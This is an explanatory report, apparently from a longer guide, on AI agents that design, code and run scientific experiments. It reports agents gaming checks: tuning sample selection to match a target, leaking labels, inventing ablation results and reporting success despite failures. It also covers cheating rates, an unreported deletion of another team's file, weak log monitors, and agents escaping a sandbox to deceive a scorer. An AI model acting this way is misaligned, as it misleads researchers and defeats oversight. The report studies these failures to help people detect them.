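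| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent must do | Best score in the first tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench | 461, from 51 papers | Design, code, run and interpret an experiment, given the question, an outline of the method and a repository without the key scripts | 0.5% fully correct |
| ResearchCodeBench | 212 | Implement a new machine-learning method | 37.3% correct |
| SciReplicate-Bench | 100, from 36 papers | Write one function inside the original repository so that it passes ten test cases | 39% correct |
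| PaperBench | 20 papers | Rebuild a paper's code from scratch and reproduce its results | 21% average partial credit |

The scores are not comparable. The headline score on EXP-Bench gives credit only if the design, code, conclusion and execution are all correct, whereas PaperBench divides each paper into many small items and measures the share an agent completes. Agents scored much higher than 0.5% on single aspects of EXP-Bench. The best implementation score, for example, was 35%.

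Many programs in these benchmarks ran but were wrong. Kong and colleagues report that 58.6% of the errors on ResearchCodeBench were semantic. In EXP-Bench, 33.2% of the programs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran, but only 14.9% both ran and suited the experiment. With Amazon's Nova Pro, 26.8% ran and none did both. Kon and colleagues do not count execution alone as success, because even a mock implementation can run without trouble. The most common failure in the coding phase was leaving out an essential component (39.7%). In the execution phase, the leading causes were misconfigured software environments (29.4%) and faulty scripts or missing files (23.8%). These percentages do not add up to a single total, so they do not give an overall share for semantic errors, and PaperBench does not classify its failures this way.

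In SciReplicate-Bench, tools helped models write more correct programs, but also led to more programs that ran and gave wrong answers. When Xiang and colleagues asked models to write each function without tools, an average of 80.3% of attempts failed with syntax errors and about 5% were correct, which leaves roughly 14% that ran and gave wrong answers. When the models could search the paper and the repository and test their code, syntax errors fell to 24.9% and correct programs rose to 23.5%, leaving about 52% that ran and gave wrong answers.

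The tools helped, but they also changed the typical failure from a program that crashed to one that ran but was wrong. About two thirds of the remaining failures were of this second kind. The models understood the algorithms much better than they coded them. Without tools, hardly any of their code worked, yet they averaged 0.73 on a measure of whether they had the right reasoning steps in the right relation.

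Some of these failures result from flaws in the benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues note that the same mathematical function can have several valid implementations with slightly different outputs, so a test that compares outputs with one reference can reject valid code. A benchmark can also contain mistakes. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a scientific-coding benchmark, found that defects in the original had made language models look weaker than they were.

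The more serious problem with the scores, including the 0.5% from EXP-Bench, is that they are too old to plan around. They belong to models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have overtaken by a wide margin on related tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53% on a test of scientific work, compared with 22% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 10% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

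*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which asks agents to reproduce papers from many disciplines, is a closer guide to late 2026. Its tasks are separate from PaperBench's. GPT-6 Astra led with an average partial score of 59.1% on 93 tasks, and passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on 13 of them (14%). Across all the models tested, the average partial score was 49.3% and the average full reproduction rate was 8.6%. Average partial scores varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. Agents had become fairly good at modelling and execution, but had more trouble reproducing the key results and leaving a workflow that could verify them.

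For someone who commissions an experiment, the gap between the partial and full scores matters more than either score. An agent that follows five of the six parts of the toy specification but gets the stopping rule wrong scores 83% by a simple count, yet its result may still be worthless. Partial credit measures how much work the agent has saved, but the validity of the comparison depends on which part the agent missed.

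### The right accuracy from the wrong samples

The AutoMat run with the matching accuracy of 0.89 shows how hard it can be to notice such a missing part. The original study trained a small neural network to predict which phases, or forms of solid structure, occur in certain heat-resistant alloys. The network outputs eight numbers for each sample, and a prediction counts as correct only if all eight are within 0.07 of the true values. By this rule, the network was right on about 89% of the test samples at temperatures between 1,250 and 1,450.

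To reproduce the claim, an agent has to find those samples. The original workflow reads the temperature from the last input column, which contains a rescaled value *x* between 0 and 1, and converts it with the formula *T* = 1,041*x* + 850. The right samples are therefore those with *x* between about 0.384 and 0.576.

The agent loaded the correct network and coded the rule for correct predictions without a mistake. It did not know which column held the temperature, so it searched 35 columns for a plausible one and chose number 18, which was wrong. It then tried several ranges, including 0.35 to 0.60, 0.38 to 0.58 and 0.40 to 0.55, and kept the combination that brought the accuracy closest to the published value. The resulting accuracy was 0.8894 on 8,411 samples, 0.0006 from the target.

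This shows that some subset of the data gives an accuracy of 0.89. With enough columns and ranges to choose from, many networks, including worse ones, would probably have such a subset. It does not show that the network works in the claimed temperature range.

The model that graded the run flagged the use of the wrong subset and gave 2 out of 5 for scientific rigor. It still gave 5 for execution, 5 for accuracy and 4 overall, which AutoMat counts as a success, so the benchmark's success rates can include runs of this kind. Depending on the agent, AutoMat's judge labeled between 5% and 22% of runs as "circular reasoning", which covers copying values from the paper and tuning settings to match the target. These figures are rough, because human experts agreed only moderately with the judge about such labels.

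At least 31 of AutoMat's 85 claims come from a single paper, according to *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in the same field. *CompMat-Bench* takes its 94 tasks from 15 studies, with no more than nine from any one, and grades them by fixed rules instead of a model's judgment.

Comparing the accuracy with the published figure could not have revealed the error, because the agent had used that comparison to choose the samples. Checking only the range might not have revealed it either. On the correct column, 0.38 to 0.58 corresponds to temperatures from about 1,246 to 1,454, which looks right unless someone checks where the numbers come from.

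Checking which samples were selected would have caught the error. The specification would name the temperature column, the conversion formula and the limits. A short program outside the agent's control would apply them to the test data and store the indices of the selected samples, and the agent's evaluation would have to use exactly that list. Column 18 would have produced a different list, so the check would have failed before anyone looked at an accuracy. Twist and colleagues want dataset selection and experimental controls written as constraints that a program can check, and this is one example. The metric row of the toy specification is another, since it requires a prediction for every one of the 2,500 test images.

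Such a check needs someone who knows which column holds the temperature. In AutoMat, experts wrote out the correct steps for every claim, but these steps were used only for grading and were not shown to the agents. A researcher running a real experiment can give the agent such steps. If the researcher does not know the column either, the specification can include an approval gate that makes the agent stop and ask before it selects any samples.

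## Turning a plan into commands for laboratory instruments

If an agent evaluates the wrong samples in a computational experiment, the researcher can correct the list and run the code again. When the code controls a pipetting robot, the same kind of mistake may use up an irreplaceable sample or drive a robot arm into a closed lid.

Laboratory procedures, called *protocols*, lead to such mistakes because people write them for trained technicians. A technician can follow the instruction "Seal the plate", but a robot needs commands to fetch the plate, carry it to the sealing machine and run the machine. (A plate is a plastic tray of small wells, often 96, each holding a separate reaction.) *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 device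 commands.

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to turn a procedure for copying DNA into robot commands. Five of them left out the command to open the thermocycler, the machine that heats and cools the samples, before inserting the plate. They left out the same step for the plate reader, which measures light from the wells. Only GPT-5 produced the whole sequence correctly at the first attempt. In a different procedure, the models' values for "room temperature" ranged from 22 to 25 °C.

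### From an imperfect protocol to device code

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles these problems in separate stages. It turns a goal and a written protocol into a workflow that machines and people carry out together.

LabCompiler looks for defects in the protocol before it writes any code. A language model proposes the smallest revision that would fix a defect, and a check compares the revision with the original to confirm that nothing else changed. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to 12 times, after which the system stops trying to automate the protocol. The system is supposed to leave questions that the available evidence cannot settle to a person. A "verified" protocol has met these criteria, but meeting them does not prove that the science is right.

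The system then describes the experiment without reference to any device. A model turns the text into a graph of operations, with their materials, quantities and dependencies. Fixed rules then rewrite this graph using 26 standard actions, such as liquid transfer, incubation and plate reading. For example, "add 100 microliters of blue dye to every occupied well" is one operation in the first graph, but becomes 17 transfers in the second if 17 wells are occupied. The system leaves missing numbers blank because a default value could change the experiment without anyone noticing.

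Next, LabCompiler groups related actions into *execution units*. Adding a liquid to a sample and mixing it can form one unit if the same device can do both. A long wait, or a measurement that a later step depends on, can start a new unit. If any of the 45 supported devices can do a whole unit, the system assigns the unit to one of them. Otherwise, it assigns the unit to a person, who receives written instructions.

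The system chooses the physical wells and deck positions, and generates code for the particular device, only after this step. It checks that the containers fit and that each setting is within the device's range. One of the centrifuges, for instance, accepts speeds from 100 to 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the device has a simulator, the code must also run in it without errors. Eight of the 45 devices, including both centrifuges and the plate washer, have no simulator, so for these the system only compares the commands with a list of what the device accepts.

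### How well the stages work

To test the repair stage, Li and colleagues introduced one defect into each of 2,000 sound protocols, using four types of defect in 500 protocols each. They deleted a necessary step, replaced a value or reagent with an incompatible one, made two distant steps contradict each other, or made an instruction too vague to follow. They also collected 259 protocols with real errors from teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and had experts correct them. A system had to name the type of defect and repair it. Two language models graded the repairs, and the team converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

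On the 2,000 protocols, LabCompiler averaged 46.9 for repair, compared with 35.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model it is built on. Codex, a general coding agent running the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, also averaged about 47, so the staged procedure mainly made up for a weaker model. LabCompiler's average rose to 54.0, above Codex's, after it compared its repairs of 400 other defective protocols with the correct versions and stored the lessons. Its score on the iGEM protocols rose from 45.8 to 55.5, although none of those protocols had contributed to the lessons.

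Recognizing a defect was much easier than repairing it. With the stored lessons, LabCompiler correctly classified 93.8% of the protocols with a deleted step but scored only 44.4 for restoring the step. Its lowest repair score, 35.3, was for vague instructions, some of which may be impossible to repair from the text. If a protocol calls for "an appropriate amount of buffer", the text may not show that the original amount was 500 microliters. A careful system would ask for the amount, but the grading scale gives zero for an unresolved defect.

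Li and colleagues tested the later stages on 100 protocols, which experts had divided into 643 execution units, 376 for machines and 267 for people.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | Best score by any model working alone | LabCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units assigned to a suitable device or correctly to a person | 47.7% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| Machine units whose code passed every check | 29.4% | 50.4% | 63.3% |
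| Fidelity of the code to the intended experiment, out of 100 | 25.5 | 46.4 | 53.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone did only slightly better than assigning every unit to a person, which would have been right about 42% of the time. LabCompiler did much better, but it still left more than a third of the machine units without usable code. The fidelity score counts units with no working code as zero, which partly explains why it is low. But even if every failed unit scored zero, the code that passed all the checks could have averaged at most about 85, so some of it must have been acceptable to the device but departed from the experiment. Nobody ran these workflows in a laboratory, so the figures do not show how many would have produced a valid result.

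### Scripts written straight from the protocol

Having a model write the robot's script directly from the protocol is simpler, but it makes the cause of a mistake hard to find. Suppose the script dispenses 50 microliters where the experiment needs 500. The protocol may have been wrong, or the model may have misread it, converted a unit incorrectly or reduced the volume to suit a small pipette. The script contains only the final number. With LabCompiler, an engineer can check the repaired protocol, the two graphs and the device code to find where 500 first became 50. The same interpretation of the protocol can also be reused for a second robot, whereas a model writing scripts directly has to interpret the protocol again.

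Choi and colleagues compared fixed rules with GPT-5 for generating device commands from 30 protocols for ELISA, a common test for proteins. GPT-5 interpreted the text in both cases. The fixed rules then produced commands faster and more accurately than GPT-5, whose commands violated constraints on pipette tips and coordinates or put steps in the wrong order. Because the fixed rules added almost no errors, nearly all the remaining ones came from the interpretation stage, so the team knew where to look. Hsu and colleagues argue that simple rules are often not enough when several robots share a laboratory, because the right sequence depends on where every plate is and which machines are open. Rules probably work best on a single platform, where engineers can list most of the cases in advance.

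A script can also look good without being executable. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models scored 77 to 86 out of 100 for the quality of their robot code, but at most 35% of any model's programs passed checks of syntax, parameters and compatibility with the robot's software. Their own staged system, ProtoPilot, passed on 96.6% of 294 tasks, and on 85% to 91% when they tested it on four makes of robot.

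Adding a second model to review translations helps only if the reviewer is critical enough. When Choi and colleagues used GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the reviewer, both approved too many translations and accuracy hardly changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, the accuracy of two mid-sized models rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

### Simulation before the physical run

PRISM, Hsu and colleagues' system, tests commands in a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the laboratory with the shapes, joints and positions of its robots. The ordinary control software sends its commands to the virtual robots. If an arm hits a closed lid, reaches for a missing plate or cannot get to its target, the simulator stops the run and sends the model a description of the problem. Of the five models that had left out the commands to open the machines, four produced a correct sequence within three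 attempts.

The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also passed the simulation on its third attempt, but its commands omitted peeling the seal off the plate before the reader measured it. The simulator detected no error because every movement was possible and it does not model liquids, chemistry or biology. On a real robot this would have been a silent error, but a researcher caught it by reading the commands.

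Asking the model to review its own work did not remove the need for simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected a step in its plan that put two plates in the reader at once, then reported that the protocol was ready. The plan still inserted plates into closed machines and held some plates at the wrong angle.

Safety limits miss similar errors. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter between an agent and an ion trap. The filter blocks commands that exceed the permitted radio power, but it does not check whether the sequence makes sense as an experiment.

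### A study of quantum spins

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave agents an entire physics study, from choosing the question to judging the result. Their instrument measures diamond defects in which a nitrogen atom sits next to a gap in the crystal. The defects glow under a green laser, and their brightness depends on their spin, a quantum property that microwave pulses can change. Each defect responds slightly differently to a pulse, which makes the combined signal hard to predict.

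Several agents proposed questions, and a lead agent rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or untestable. The proposals kept repeating a few ideas until a manager agent excluded these from the instructions. The remaining question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the signal for every sequence of up to *L* pulses that differ only in phase. The lead agent proved that the answer is *L*² + 1 if each defect's response to the pulses stays constant during a sequence. For three pulses, that is 10 measurements, whereas the original proposal showed only that 91 were enough.

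To test this law, the agents planned to measure ten calibration sequences and use them to predict four others. The lead agent rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four values, so a match would not have favored the law. In the new design, interpolation predicted a value of zero for a particular combination of the four signals, while the law predicted a nonzero value. The lead agent set the tolerances and controls before data collection began. The agent running the instrument had to finalize its predictions before analysing the four target signals.

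The first run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two controls failed. These controls tested whether shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount left the signal unchanged, as it should. The signal had drifted up by 7.6% during the morning, then jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Two control programs had alternated every ten minutes, so they sampled the drifting signal at different times. The lead agent and the manager had introduced this weakness by replacing the initial plan's randomized 66-second cycles with the longer blocks.

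The lead agent declared the run inconclusive despite the accurate predictions. After two pilot runs, the agents put the phase shifts into a single program and measured for six hours, keeping the same acceptance criteria. This time all the controls passed. The combined signal was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, and the value predicted from the law was 39.7 ± 1.3.

People assembled the apparatus, described it to the agents and set limits on voltage and power, and a safety agent applied those limits. The paper's list of contributions also credits Mansouri with analysing the data and drafting the manuscript, so it is unclear how much of that work the agents did alone. Agents do not always find the cause of a problem. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), agents operating a microscope adapted to some unexpected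 conditions but misunderstood others, and sometimes needed information or physical help from a person.

### What a physical measurement can check

The diamond experiment could have shown that the agents were wrong, because the combined signal would have been close to zero if interpolation had been right. A physical control can also expose a failed procedure. When ProtoPilot first inserted assembled DNA into bacteria, colonies grew even on the control plate, where an antibiotic should have prevented them. ProtoPilot attributed the growth to inactive antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It changed both at once, and no colonies grew on the control plate the second time, but it is unclear which change solved the problem.

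A measurement that matches a law's prediction is evidence for the law, but much weaker evidence that the analysis code reads the instrument correctly. Suppose the code in the diamond experiment had multiplied every signal by 1.1. The measured value would have been 44.0 instead of 40.0, but the prediction would also have risen, to 43.7, because it was calculated from calibration signals that went through the same code. The two would still have agreed, and the agreement would still have supported the law, but the reported signal would have been 10% too high.

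The lead agent could not have checked this, because it worked from written reports while the raw photon counts stayed on the instrument's computer. The analysis code did contain an error. In one diagnostic, a number exceeded the 32 bits reserved for it, and the calculated uncertainty came out undefined. This made the error obvious, and the agent running the instrument fixed it. If the overflow had produced a plausible value instead, the reports would have included that value with no sign of the mistake.

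An agent's report that it took a measurement needs checking at the instrument. *APEXA* (2026), on automating data processing at an X-ray facility, warns that a network gateway can silently drop an agent's command, so a check of the agent's claimed output could approve a result from a command that never ran. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), which describes an agent-run camera for monitoring fruit flies, recommends keeping copies of the original images where the agent cannot alter them and reviewing every change to code that produces a measurement.

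Samples of known concentration, called standards, test the instrument and the code together, but only within the range they cover. Choi and colleagues had their robot measure protein in five batches of serum, using standards of 5 to 25 micrograms per milliliter. The protocol passed validation on the first attempt and the robot completed it. The five results ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 micrograms per milliliter, all below the weakest standard, so they depend on extrapolating the calibration line. A one-line check that each result lies within the range of the standards would have flagged all five.

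## Running the code and repairing it

Newly written experiment code often crashes, although Choi and colleagues' robot completed its protein measurement on the first attempt. The error message usually gives the type of error and the line number, which the model uses to edit the code before the harness runs it again. This repeats until the code meets some definition of success or the time, money or allowed attempts run out.

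An error message helps the agent fix a crash, but not judge how the fix affects the experiment. In the toy experiment, the seventeenth run exceeded the machine's memory, and the agent continued with fewer images at a time. Suppose it had done the 15 baseline runs first, so that the crash came in the second augmented run, and that it halved the batch from 100 images to 50. Every run would still end after 5,000 updates, as the specification requires, but the last 14 augmented runs would each process 250,000 images, counting repeats, while every baseline run processed 500,000. The code would run without crashing, but the comparison between augmented and baseline runs would no longer be fair.

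The specification requires the configuration files of the two arms to differ in only one line. Checking this would catch the new batch size only if the agent changed it in the configuration file and not in the training script. A better repair loads 50 images at a time but updates the classifier after every second group, which keeps the effective batch size at 100. Otherwise the agent should restart all 30 runs with the smaller batch. Twist and colleagues treat an automatic fix as a candidate that needs new tests and a new check against the scientific method before it goes back into the experiment.

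### A loop that stops at a result file

Harnesses often use a simple definition of success, because a program can easily check whether a file exists but not whether an experiment followed its plan. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop in detail. The system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts with a published paper and its code, tries to improve the paper's method, and writes a new paper about the result. Claude Code edits the files but has no permission to run them, so the harness runs them.

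In the first stage, four candidate implementations of the idea run in parallel. The agent writes a script for each, and the harness runs it along with a second program that plots the results. The harness labels the code "Non-Buggy" if a result file appears and "Buggy" otherwise. Once one candidate is labeled "Non-Buggy", its code can go on to the next stage. If all four fail, the harness chooses new candidates, either by starting again from the original code or by sending a broken version back to the agent with its output and error messages. This stage runs for 12 iterations.

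"Non-Buggy" therefore means only that the program ran far enough to write its results. The toy script with the misspelled switch, which trained both arms identically, and a script that trained nothing and wrote 30 invented accuracies to a file would both get this label.

In the second stage, the agent has 50 iterations to improve the method until it beats the original. Success now means a higher score, which the agent sometimes achieved by invalid means. One of the original papers, for example, presents a method for recognizing images that belong to none of the classes a model has to identify. The standard evaluation code processes a batch of images from known classes, then a batch from unknown classes, and measures how well the method's scores separate the two kinds. The agent added calculations that normalized values within each batch. Because every batch contained only one kind of image,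 its average and spread gave the method information about the right answer that it was not supposed to have.

This is a form of data leakage. The code ran, produced a result file and beat the baseline, so it met both definitions of success even though the gain was false. Mixing the two kinds of image in every batch would probably have exposed the problem. Miyai and colleagues write that a human expert recognizes it immediately, but that the agent often arrived at such solutions while trying to raise the score. They expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve, though the agent in their study used a model from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.

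When they checked three finished papers against the code, they found no invalid methods of this kind. However, an expert had picked those three from 18 generated papers after examining the results and the code, so the check does not show how often an unsupervised system would avoid such errors. Repeated editing had also made the code hard to describe. One of the three papers presented a step as part of the method, although it was only an option in the code and the experiments did not use it.

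A similar problem arose when the loop repaired text instead of code. An automated reviewer would criticize a paper for having too few *ablation studies*, which are tests that remove one component at a time. The writing agent often invented the missing studies, and the review score went up. Explicitly instructing the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a detailed, structured summary of the real results helped more, but the final papers still described some experiments that had never been run.

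### What retries do to the number of wrong results

A hypothetical calculation shows how a loop that repairs only crashes affects silent errors. Suppose each draft of a script crashes with probability 0.60, runs but is wrong with probability 0.15, and runs correctly with probability 0.25. The drafts are independent, and the harness accepts the first one that runs, allowing up to five.

An attempt ends without a running script only if all five drafts crash, which has a probability of 0.60⁵, or about 0.078. The harness counts a running script as a success, so the loop raises the measured success rate from 40% with a single draft to 92.2%.

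Of the drafts that run, 37.5% (0.15/0.40) are wrong, and this share is the same for the fifth draft as for the first. Because many more attempts now end in a running script, correct scripts rise from 25% to 57.6% of attempts and wrong ones from 15% to 34.6%, and the loop gives the researcher no way to distinguish the two.

Real repairs depend on the drafts they fix. An agent that reads an error message may remove whatever caused the error, and the hardest part of the method is a likely cause. Suppose the first draft has the same chances as before, but each repair tends to replace the hard method with an easier one. Repairs then crash less often, with probability 0.40. They run but are wrong with probability 0.40, and are right with probability 0.20.

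| Hypothetical loop | Attempts ending in a running script | Right | Wrong | Share of running scripts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 40.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 37.5% |
| Up to five independent drafts | 92.2% | 57.6% | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| Up to five drafts, with repairs that simplify the method | 98.5% | 44.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |

The loop that simplifies has the highest success rate by the harness's measure, but it produces more wrong results than right ones. Each repair is only 5 percentage points less likely to be right than an independent draft, but the share of attempts with a right result falls by 13 points because the loop ends once a script runs, even if the script is wrong. The agent then never writes a later draft that might have been right.

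Detecting silent errors therefore helps more than allowing extra retries. If a perfect test rejected every wrong script, up to five independent drafts would give a correct result in 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76.3%, of attempts. The other 23.7% would visibly fail without giving a result. Real tests are imperfect, but catching even some of the wrong scripts gives the agent more chances to write a correct one.

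Reported failure rates can also leave out silent errors. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) was an early independent test of Sakana AI's 2024 AI Scientist. The system attempted 12 research cycles on energy-efficient recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films or products. Papoyan's *AI Scientist in Practice* reports that coding errors stopped five of the 12 (42%). It repeated the exercise with eight experiments, of which three failed (38%).

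Papoyan counted a research cycle as failed if it ended in an unhandled program error, so a cycle that finished with a wrong result would count as a success. Some of the papers from the earlier test contained numbers that contradicted each other. The system changed very little of its code between iterations, about 8% in the test by Beel and colleagues and less than 1% in Papoyan's. Such small edits probably avoid some crashes, but they limit which ideas the system can try. These failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, because Papoyan used a model from May 2024 and current agents are much better at getting code to run.

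### Repairs that replace the planned method

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe simplifying repairs in practice. They tried to take four machine-learning ideas from proposal to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents handled tasks such as planning and evaluation, while Claude Code wrote the experiments and ran them on a cloud service. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science, a conference for research with AI authors.

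The clearest case of drift came from an attempt to improve planning in uncertain environments. The idea was to combine a model that predicts several possible outcomes of an action with a planner that searches those outcomes as a tree, and to train the two together. The agent had written the planner to handle one situation at a time, but the training code passed it whole batches. This multiplied the computation, and the program completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour before hitting the cloud service's time limits.

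Claude Code replaced the tree search, which was half of the idea, with a standard *actor-critic* method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. In its log, it described the new version as "vastly more efficient" and as preserving the project's core idea of joint training. A faithful repair would have made the planner work on batches, or saved the program's progress so that it could resume after each interruption.

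The evaluation agent noticed that the program no longer matched its name, Stochastic Differentiable Tree Search. It called the change a sound technical choice that the researchers should document. It also found that the experiment could not have tested the idea in any case, because the environment was so easy that both the new method and the baseline had almost no catastrophic failures. The experiment also used only one seed.

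In another failed attempt, errors accumulated over several repairs. The plan was to test a new training objective for Dreamer, a system that learns to act by predicting what will happen next. This required a working copy of Dreamer as the baseline. The agent rewrote Dreamer using a different software library, which caused a series of mismatches in data formats and image sizes. It also passed the program placeholder rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so the network that judges actions had nothing to learn from. Another line of code stopped the new objective's training signal from reaching the model.

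Both arms of the comparison were now broken. The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agents tested the hypothesis anyway. Running the baseline first and comparing it with its published performance would have revealed the failure before the agents started on the new method. The harness could enforce that order, for example by blocking the new method until the baseline comes within 5% of the published figure.

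The remaining failure was in a study of agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. A code generator other than Claude Code had to put the whole study in a single file, and it produced a simplified version that it labelled a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton", meaning a bare prototype. The model also kept returning to an outdated software library because it attributed unrelated errors to the newer one it had been told to use. More retries would not have helped much with this problem, because the model kept making the same wrong diagnosis.

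Trehan and Chopra found that agents consistently reported success despite clear failures. Even the successful project had this problem. It tried to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers, by measuring how much the model's answers vary. The detector missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, and the system sensibly turned the project into a study of why the method fails. But people had to point out that some outputs were degenerate and some results were not statistically significant. The paper's first drafts still emphasized the positive findings and played down these weaknesses.

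One cause was that the evaluation relied on reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. If a coding agent's report leaves out a failure, an evaluator that reads only the report cannot discover it. Trehan and Chopra therefore recommend evaluating the logs and original data directly. They also recommend separating writing code from running it, so that a person or a program can inspect each repair before it runs. Jr. AI Scientist already separates the two, but its harness runs the code without inspecting it first.

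Four projects are too few to show how common these failures are, and the study did not count the failures systematically. The models also date from 2025. Only the fourth attempt succeeded, and the team had chosen that idea because it was easier to implement, so the success does not show that the process had improved.

### How often agents cheat

An agent that replaces a tree search with a simpler method may be honestly trying to get the program working, but an agent can also exploit the way success is defined. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In the toy experiment, an agent that has to produce a gain could do this by editing the accuracy function or training on the test images.

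The rate of cheating varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, covers agents built on 20 models. It lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, the four open-weight models between 16.6% and 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

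Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, more than three times as high as Opus 5.5, so a researcher should look up the exact model rather than rely on the developer's name. Small differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

Some of the scenarios resemble situations in experiments. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared *build cache*, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent that runs out of disk space during the toy experiment could delete the stored predictions from earlier runs, and then nobody could check the accuracies of those runs.

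But the 4.1% rate can't be read as the share of experiments that will contain cheating, because a long experiment may offer dozens of opportunities to cheat or hardly any, and the scenarios are not a sample of research projects. The rate also excludes honest mistakes, such as misreading "50 epochs" or normalizing values within the wrong batches. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. That warning seems a reasonable basis for choosing between models, but not for estimating how many results are false.

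HackBench, a test by researchers at Meta, is closer to experimental work. It measures how well models detect cheating in the logs of research agents. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 169 logs in which agents altered evaluation code, took test data or selected favorable results. The agent cheated on its own in 41 of them, and the researchers inserted cheating commands into the other 128. The logs averaged 264 commands each, and the median log had one cheating command.

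The best model on HackBench, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of its accusations that were correct. A model that found 65% of the cheating commands and was right in 65% of its accusations would score about the same. All but two of the models scored below 53. These results show that having another model read an agent's log is an unreliable way to catch cheating. HackBench does not measure how often research agents cheat, because the researchers collected logs that contained cheating.

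An agent's instructions and what it sees of other agents' work also affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, as it is in many repair loops, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

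This matters for systems that develop several candidates in parallel. If the candidates share a record, rejecting one invalid script may not be enough, because the others can copy its trick from the record. Vaid's results suggest keeping the candidates' records separate, or removing rejected scripts before other agents can read them. Separate records do not help if the harness accepts the invalid script. For example, Jr. AI Scientist often builds on the best-performing code so far in its second stage, so later versions could inherit a false gain.

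Limits on a run should be set where the agent can't change them, because some systems have altered their own. Even external restrictions can fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment meant to keep them offline. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

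## Finding errors in code that runs without crashing

Limits on time and storage do not catch a program that stays within them but computes the wrong thing. Such a program gives no error message, so someone has to look for the error, and the right test depends on where it arose.

### Five silent errors in the toy experiment

Data leakage often comes from doing two reasonable steps in the wrong order:

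```
images = photos + mirror(photos)
train, test = random_split(images, test_share=0.2)
```

The plan specification rules out this leak by fixing the split before any mirroring. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, gives an example of a less direct leak, in which a program rescales its data using an average over the training and test data together. In the toy experiment, this would give the classifier information about the brightness of the test images but not their labels, so it would probably inflate the accuracy only a little. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists a cruder error, in which an agent evaluates a model on synthetic data that the same model produced.

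A metric can have the right name and still be wrong:

```
scores = [accuracy(batch) for batch in batches(test, size=64)]
report(mean(scores))
```

The 2,500 test images fill 39 batches of 64 and leave four images for the last batch. This code gives all 40 batches the same weight, so those four images can move the reported accuracy by 2.5 points, twice the average gain in the toy experiment. In a correct calculation, they could move it by only 0.16 points.

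The agent may also write the intervention correctly but never switch it on:

```
if config.get("miror", False):
    train = train + mirror(train)
```

The configuration file contains "mirror", so the program defaults to False and mirrors nothing. Samsonau's tool found a similar fault in a published repository, where the program accepts a seed but never passes it to the random number generators, so two runs with the same seed split the data differently.

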